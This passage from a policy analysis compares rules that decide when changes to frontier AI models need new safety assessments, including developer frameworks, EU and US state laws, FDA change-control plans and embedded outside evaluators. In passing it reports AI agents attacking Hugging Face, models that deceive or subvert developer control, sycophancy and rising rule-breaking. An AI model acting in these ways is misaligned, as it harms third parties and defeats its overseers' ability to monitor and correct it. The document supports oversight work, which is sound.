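2. Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automating AI research. It then has 30 days to publish.

The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", so Anthropic decides whether a release qualifies. A series of modest improvements might never trigger a separate analysis, though the next Risk Report would have to cover them all.

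A Risk Report can describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If the next report appears six months later, the information in the latest one may be seven months old by then, and Anthropic would usually have released three more Opus models in that time. However, Risk Reports cover more than system cards do. Anthropic has to assess its models, safeguards and internal practices together, and explain any noteworthy departure from the safeguards it described in the previous report. It may analyze similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

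Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic's board of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also request a review. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, which is fast enough to finish before most successor models are released.

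The policy changes faster than the models. Anthropic issued versions 3.0 to 3.4 at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days, and version 3.3 revised the rule for analyses between reports. Checking whether Anthropic followed its rule for a given release therefore requires finding the version in force when the model was released.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies more on the type of change. The April 2025 version covers every new frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if earlier findings about capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. An incremental update needs the full process if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

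OpenAI may soon replace this version of its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The stage-by-stage safety reviews that OpenAI described in November can catch risks that arise before launch, but changing a safeguard after launch does not move the model to a new stage.

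OpenAI's *Safety* page lists the system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, dated 26 October, as an addendum to the one for GPT-6 Astra. An addendum saves time if the two models are alike in the ways that matter for safety. A shared family name doesn't show that they are, since OpenAI had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less aligned than GPT-6 Astra.

Google DeepMind began with numerical triggers like Anthropic's. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The framework's 2025 versions instead call for regular testing of the most powerful models, with thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability. Without a stated interval, Google has room to test more thoroughly, but outsiders cannot tell when a test is overdue.

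### What the law counts as a change

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under its July 2025 text, a developer must update its report on a model if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. Such reasons include more post-training, new tools, a serious incident, and a better evaluation method that undermines the old results. The last would cover a case like GPT-6 Astra's, where a new harness greatly raised the score of an unchanged model.

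A developer that deliberately changes a model has to finish updating the report before making the change available. The most capable models on the market also need an updated report at least every six months. A developer can skip that periodic update if the model has not changed, or if the developer will release a more capable one within a month.

The Code also spares developers from repeating the full assessment for a model that is similarly safe to one they have already fully assessed, such as a minor variant. The newer model must do at most slightly better on lightweight tests of dangerous capabilities, and the developer must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. But lightweight tests can miss changes in how a model behaves as an agent, such as the rise in rule-breaking from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

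A separate European Commission guideline covers companies that modify somebody else's model. As a rough test, such a company takes on the duties of a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold mainly suits fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the serving layer. It is also a poor guide to danger, because someone can remove a model's safeguards with far less computing power.

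California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Ristea and Mavroudis summarize this as a duty to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". The law sets no numerical threshold for what counts as substantial, but large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide, and must review those frameworks at least once a year. Anthropic keeps its compliance with SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the policy's thresholds don't determine which modifications Anthropic treats as substantial under the law.

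New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, so developers will probably have to decide under both laws whether a change is substantial. Illinois requires annual audits from 2028, whether or not anyone considers a change substantial, but OpenAI or Anthropic would normally replace a leading model about five times between audits.

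### One changed classifier

Suppose a developer retrains the classifier that blocks requests about biological weapons, because the old version blocked too many requests from biology students. The model's weights stay the same, but the new classifier lets through more harmless questions and perhaps some dangerous ones.

| Rule | Main trigger | Effect of the changed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Measured capability or six months | No new capability assessment |
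| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Anthropic reports a noteworthy change, generally in the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New model or changed deployment | New evaluation if the old findings on safeguards no longer reasonably apply |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Regular capability tests | No new capability test, though Google may review its safeguards |
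| EU Code of Practice | Six months or a material change | Updated report if the change undermines the grounds for accepting the risk |
| European Commission guideline | A third of the original computing power | None |
| California | New or substantially modified model | Depends on how the developer defines a substantial modification |
| New York, from 2027 | Similar to California's | Probably the same as in California |
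| Illinois, from 2028 | One year | At most, examination in the next annual audit |

Anthropic promises to keep its protections against biological weapons at least as strong as before, with classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which it introduced in 2025. A clearly weaker classifier would therefore break the policy, even though it triggers no capability assessment. Anthropic also promises to make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. It could hardly do that without testing the new classifier, but the policy does not specify a test or a deadline.

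The OpenAI and EU rules are partly circular. A developer must reassess if the new classifier has materially weakened its safety case, but it cannot know this until it tests the classifier. A developer that expects no harm may therefore never run the test that would reveal it. OpenAI made this kind of mistake in April 2025, when it expected a GPT-4o update to have only a subtle effect.

The EU rule is unclear about whether a separate classifier is part of the "model". Ristea and Mavroudis use a definition that includes filters. Under that definition, a safety result from before a classifier change doesn't automatically apply to the changed system, whether or not the change weakened the classifier.

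### Triggers based on behavior

Abraham and Bucknall argue that rules about "material" or "substantial" changes rarely specify what a developer should measure. They propose three triggers, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation and possibly reconsider the model's legal status |
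| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, a classifier, routing, tools, retrieval, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The changed classifier would set off the component trigger at once, without anyone first having to decide whether the change was material. If the fixed safety test then showed significantly fewer refusals, the capability trigger would require a full evaluation as well. For this to work, testers have to run the safety test on the whole served system, because a test of the model alone would miss the classifier.

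The proposal would have handled some past incidents better than others. It would have required xAI to disclose the instructions that altered Grok's behavior in July 2025, but only after the update had gone live. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o would probably have set off the drift trigger, but this might have led only to a documentation update, because the model had not gained a dangerous capability and its refusals had not necessarily changed. A fixed safety test that included sycophancy could have led to a stronger response.

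Abraham and Bucknall offer any numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviors matter most. Random variation makes these choices difficult. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, a test contains 500 of them, and a change of two percentage points triggers a full evaluation. If the replies vary independently, the difference between two runs of an unchanged model has a standard deviation of

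√(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 500) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

Such a model would cross the threshold by chance about once in seven comparisons. With 5,000 requests it would almost never do so, but each check would cost ten times as much. A regulator that wanted a sensitive trigger would have to pay for a large test or accept many unnecessary evaluations.

Providers can also tune their systems to a fixed test. A company could adjust a new classifier until its score on the reference test matched the old classifier's, while its behavior on other requests got worse. This can happen unintentionally, because engineers who repeatedly check their work against the same test tend to keep the changes that pass it. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the questions regularly or giving qualified outsiders a private set, but they expect this to reduce the problem rather than eliminate it. Replacing the questions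 also makes it harder to compare scores over time, unless the tester runs the old and new questions side by side for a while.

Outsiders would also need permission to run such tests. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a legal safe harbor that would protect good-faith benchmarking from restrictions in providers' terms of service. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The proposal fits open-weight models less well, because the original developer does not control what others do to the weights.

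### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize some updates to an AI medical device in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to authorize these plans in 2022, and the FDA finalized its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

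A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the intended changes, specific enough for the FDA to assess them.
2. A protocol for making and testing each change, including the data, the measures of performance, the results that count as a pass, and how the manufacturer will deliver the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

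For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new types of scanner if the updated software finds at least as many strokes in an independent set of scans as it did before. If the update fails this test, the company cannot release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to diagnose tumors as well, it needs a new submission, because that is a different intended use.

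A frontier developer could write a similar plan for the retrained classifier. The plan might permit retraining on new jailbreaks and on harmless questions that the old version wrongly blocked. Before each release, the developer would test the complete system against a fixed set of attacks and a private set. It would release the new classifier only if the number of successful attacks did not rise, and would restore the old one if monitoring later found a problem. The plan would not cover a more capable model or a new tool that let the model act on other computers.

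To justify even this narrow plan, the developer would have to know several things that a medical manufacturer can establish more easily:

- **How well the test predicts harm.** Doctors can later confirm whether a patient had a stroke. A developer seldom learns whether a blocked request would have led to an attack, or whether an answered one did.
- **How large an undetected failure could be.** If none of 300 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate on similar attacks could still plausibly be 1%. The figure gives no assurance about a new type of jailbreak.
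- **Whether changes interact.** Changes that look beneficial alone can do harm together, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. A plan would have to limit how many changes the developer can make before it tests them together.
- **What people will use the system for.** A stroke detector has one stated purpose. A general-purpose model has an open-ended range of uses, so no test set can represent them all.

A plan is therefore more realistic for routine changes to filters, routing and serving software than for new weights. Existing rules also handle these routine changes worst. But someone would have to approve the plan, and none of the American rules described above gives a regulator the FDA's power to keep a frontier model off the market until it has reviewed the evidence. A developer could still publish a plan voluntarily, and outsiders could check whether it had followed its own limits.

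### The embedded-evaluator pledges

Another alternative to assessing each release is to place outside evaluators inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues for this approach in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Like METR before it, Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late for dangers from internal use. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo adds that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face long before any final-checkpoint test could have revealed the problem.

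Some findings could outlast a single model, as with METR's assessments of developers. Embedded evaluators could also follow changes as they happen instead of waiting for a launch.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will assess.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
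| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two assessments, narrower than METR's own October proposal |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behavior such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo's terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the six weeks come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI offers the evaluators access to resources such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR had much less access when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

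It still falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

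These limits matter because employees can point evaluators to problems the evaluators would not think to look for. An employee worried about a rushed safety test may not want to raise the concern through the company. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Apollo secured some protection for its conclusions. According to thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions and disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know that evidence was missing. METR's earlier agreements let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information.

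Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an assessment cannot be independent if OpenAI controls so much of the access. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article cites come largely from the companies' own announcements. The article also describes the practical limits of an earlier investigation, in which two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A team of six with four months should be able to read far more of the material itself.

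The new assessments will not keep up with every release either. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day after it announced the agreements. If Apollo started immediately, it would finish in mid-March 2027. At OpenAI's average interval of 68 days, another leading model would arrive in late January. Apollo's findings about training incentives could still apply to that model if OpenAI trained it in much the same way, but someone would have to check the training first.

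The evaluators might not notice a changed classifier. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. An evaluator with permanent access could examine each change to the public safeguards as engineers made it, but none of the four assessments, as announced, includes that task.
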